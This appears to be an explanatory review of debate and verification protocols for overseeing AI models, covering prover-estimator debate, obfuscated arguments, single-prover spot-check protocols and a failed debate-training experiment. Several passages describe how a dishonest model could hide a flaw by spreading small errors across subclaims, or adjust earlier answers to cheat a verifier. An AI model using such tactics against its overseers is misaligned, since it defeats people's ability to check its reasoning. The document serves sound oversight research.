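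An honest estimator doesn't need the argument to be stable. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator of moderate size that limits the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small error. The prover can therefore earn much more only by answering more questions correctly. If the errors are small enough and the prover has stable arguments for nearly all questions, it answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time at equilibrium, where ε is a small error rate chosen in advance. This assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then learns a good response.

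The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but not how to find it. It builds the estimator by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and each step uses the true answers to the subclaims, which could take exponentially long to work out. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training, which uses only human rulings, produces something similar.

The paper's 2025 preprint contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using *conditional* probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The July 2026 version uses *marginal* probabilities (the probability of each subclaim taken alone). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

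### Arguments without a stable form

Many correct arguments seem to have no stable form. In a mathematical proof, for example, every step has to be right. When a claim depends on both halves of an argument, ρ is 2, and over 20 rounds the reward for honesty shrinks to about one two-millionth of the maximum. Developers would need something like ρ^d debates (2^20, or about a million) to get a useful training signal. They would need about as many if the challenger guessed at random.

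This happens because honest and dishonest arguments can look alike, which also confused the judges in the physics debates. Suppose the conclusion is true but a dishonest estimator gives it 0%. The estimator can then give the two halves of the argument 50% each, the next subclaims 75%, and so on up to 99.9999%. An honest estimator gives the same numbers for an argument with one hidden flaw.

If the argument has redundancy, the dishonest estimator can't divide its error into such small parts. Suppose each claim has three subclaims, all true, and holds if any two of them do. To keep the conclusion at 0%, the estimator must always make at least two subclaims false, so it has to be wrong by at least two-thirds about one of them. After 13 rounds, its error on the final claim can be as small as about 0.5%, compared with 0.0001% after 20 rounds of halving. The table gives the number of debates needed,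 up to a constant factor, for arguments with at least a million final claims.

| A claim holds if | Rounds | ρ | Debates needed (ρ^d) | Factor in estimator's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both subclaims hold | 20 | 2 | about 1 million | 128 |
| all ten subclaims hold | 6 | 10 | 1 million | about 11 billion |
| two of three subclaims hold | 13 | 1.5 | 195 | 1,536 |
| five of nine subclaims hold | 7 | 1.8 | 61 | about 1.2 billion |

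The last column is q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. It appears in the bound on the estimator's size because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of answers. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than the payoff for honesty. Real estimators may need much less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem favours splits with very few subclaims.

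Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some correct arguments. They argue that this is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones, and rejecting both is safer. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. The prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training would reward it for finding it. If the model can't find stable arguments, its average payoff stays below a known threshold, so developers could see that training had not worked.

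This reply is more convincing for some subjects than for others. A claim that a drug works can rest on many studies, and researchers could repeat a wage study's analysis with records from three regions. The repetitions help only if their errors are independent, and all three analyses might contain the same error about people who left the programme early. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write proofs in Lean and keeping debate for less exact claims. They hope that most important questions fall into one of these two groups, but nobody has shown this, and a long legal argument in which every clause matters might belong to neither.

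### Writing the argument out in full

If the whole argument is short enough to write down, no debater has to guess. Barnes and Christiano suggest that each side could write out its full proof and a model trained to imitate human judgement could check every step. The pointing protocol relies on the same condition, which reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check quickly, using some randomness.

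A million steps of 50 tokens each come to 50 million tokens, less than 1% of what Claude produced during the first Fermat run. If the checking model wrongly objected to one sound step in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms. If it also caught the real flaw, a person could rule on about 101 steps instead of a million. A developer with a reliable checking model could therefore find a single hidden flaw in a million steps at manageable expense, although a person checking steps at random would have serious difficulty finding it.

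This helps less as the argument gets longer. In a software project, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Nobody could write out a check of all the possible factors of RSA-2048.

### Proofs with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a *verifier* with little time instead questions a single untrusted prover about a computation that consults human judgement many times. The computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers never changes the result.

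Robustness makes spot checks reliable. Suppose ε is 1%, and the prover has listed every question people would be asked, with a prediction of their answer to each. If more than 1% of the predictions are wrong, 299 random checks will expose at least one with 95% probability. If 1% or fewer are wrong, the result is still correct. The verifier must also confirm that the prover listed the right questions and worked out the result correctly. Known methods can do this for ordinary computations without further human answers.

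Later questions may depend on earlier answers, which makes cheating easier. In the review of caffeine studies, for example, the final analysis includes only the studies that people judged sound. A dishonest prover could adjust its earlier answers once it knew which later answers the verifier wanted to see. The protocol prevents this by making the prover first send *checksums*, short summaries that its answers must later match.

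One version is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers it needs grows roughly as the number of layers of dependent questions divided by ε. Another version is secure only against provers with realistic computing power, but it needs a fixed number of rounds and a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. Neither number of answers depends directly on how many judgements the computation uses. A further protocol needs one query, but it works only when the source of answers has a special mathematical structure. A database can be converted to have this structure, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgement.

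Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this sort can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues reply that human judgement contains errors anyway, so a result that a few wrong answers could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

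Asking more people doesn't help much with a conclusion that needs every answer to be right. Suppose it depends on 1,000 questions and 100 people answer each one. Changing 51 of the 100,000 answers can reverse one majority and therefore the conclusion. The computation tolerates only about 0.05% wrong answers, so the verifier needs about 6,000 spot checks, although there are only 1,000 questions. The argument itself has to be redundant, with several independent reasons for the conclusion, as in prover-estimator debate.

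### How well models find flaws and learn to debate

Obfuscated arguments are a practical problem only if models can't find the flaws that other models produce. On the Who&When logs of failed AI agents, the best methods found the faulty step about half the time. But those logs are far shorter than a million steps, and nobody had tried to hide the errors in them.

Finding the flaw half the time would probably be enough for training, because a dishonest defender would lose about half its debates, while an honest one with a sound argument would lose only when the judge ruled wrongly. But training could teach defenders to write arguments in which a challenger's success rate falls from a half towards 1/T. Measuring this would require long arguments with flaws that a model had hidden on purpose, and challengers that had trained against such arguments.

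Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final claims in place of a human, by majority vote over several checks.

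Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' rulings. They updated the prover in every fifth iteration to increase its rewards. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator has to adapt to a prover that changes slowly.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its original behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion version trained for four days. In one transcript from the 3-billion model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

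Guan and Hou say the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale, because the incentives in the theory don't turn into something that gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment is too small to support this. The prover received only 20 updates in 100 iterations, and the protocol depends on breaking claims into relevant parts, so it can't be tested with a model that can't do this. They also kept the debates short and did not measure obfuscation, so the results don't show whether the protocol prevents it. They recommend training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate, and only then testing the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws.
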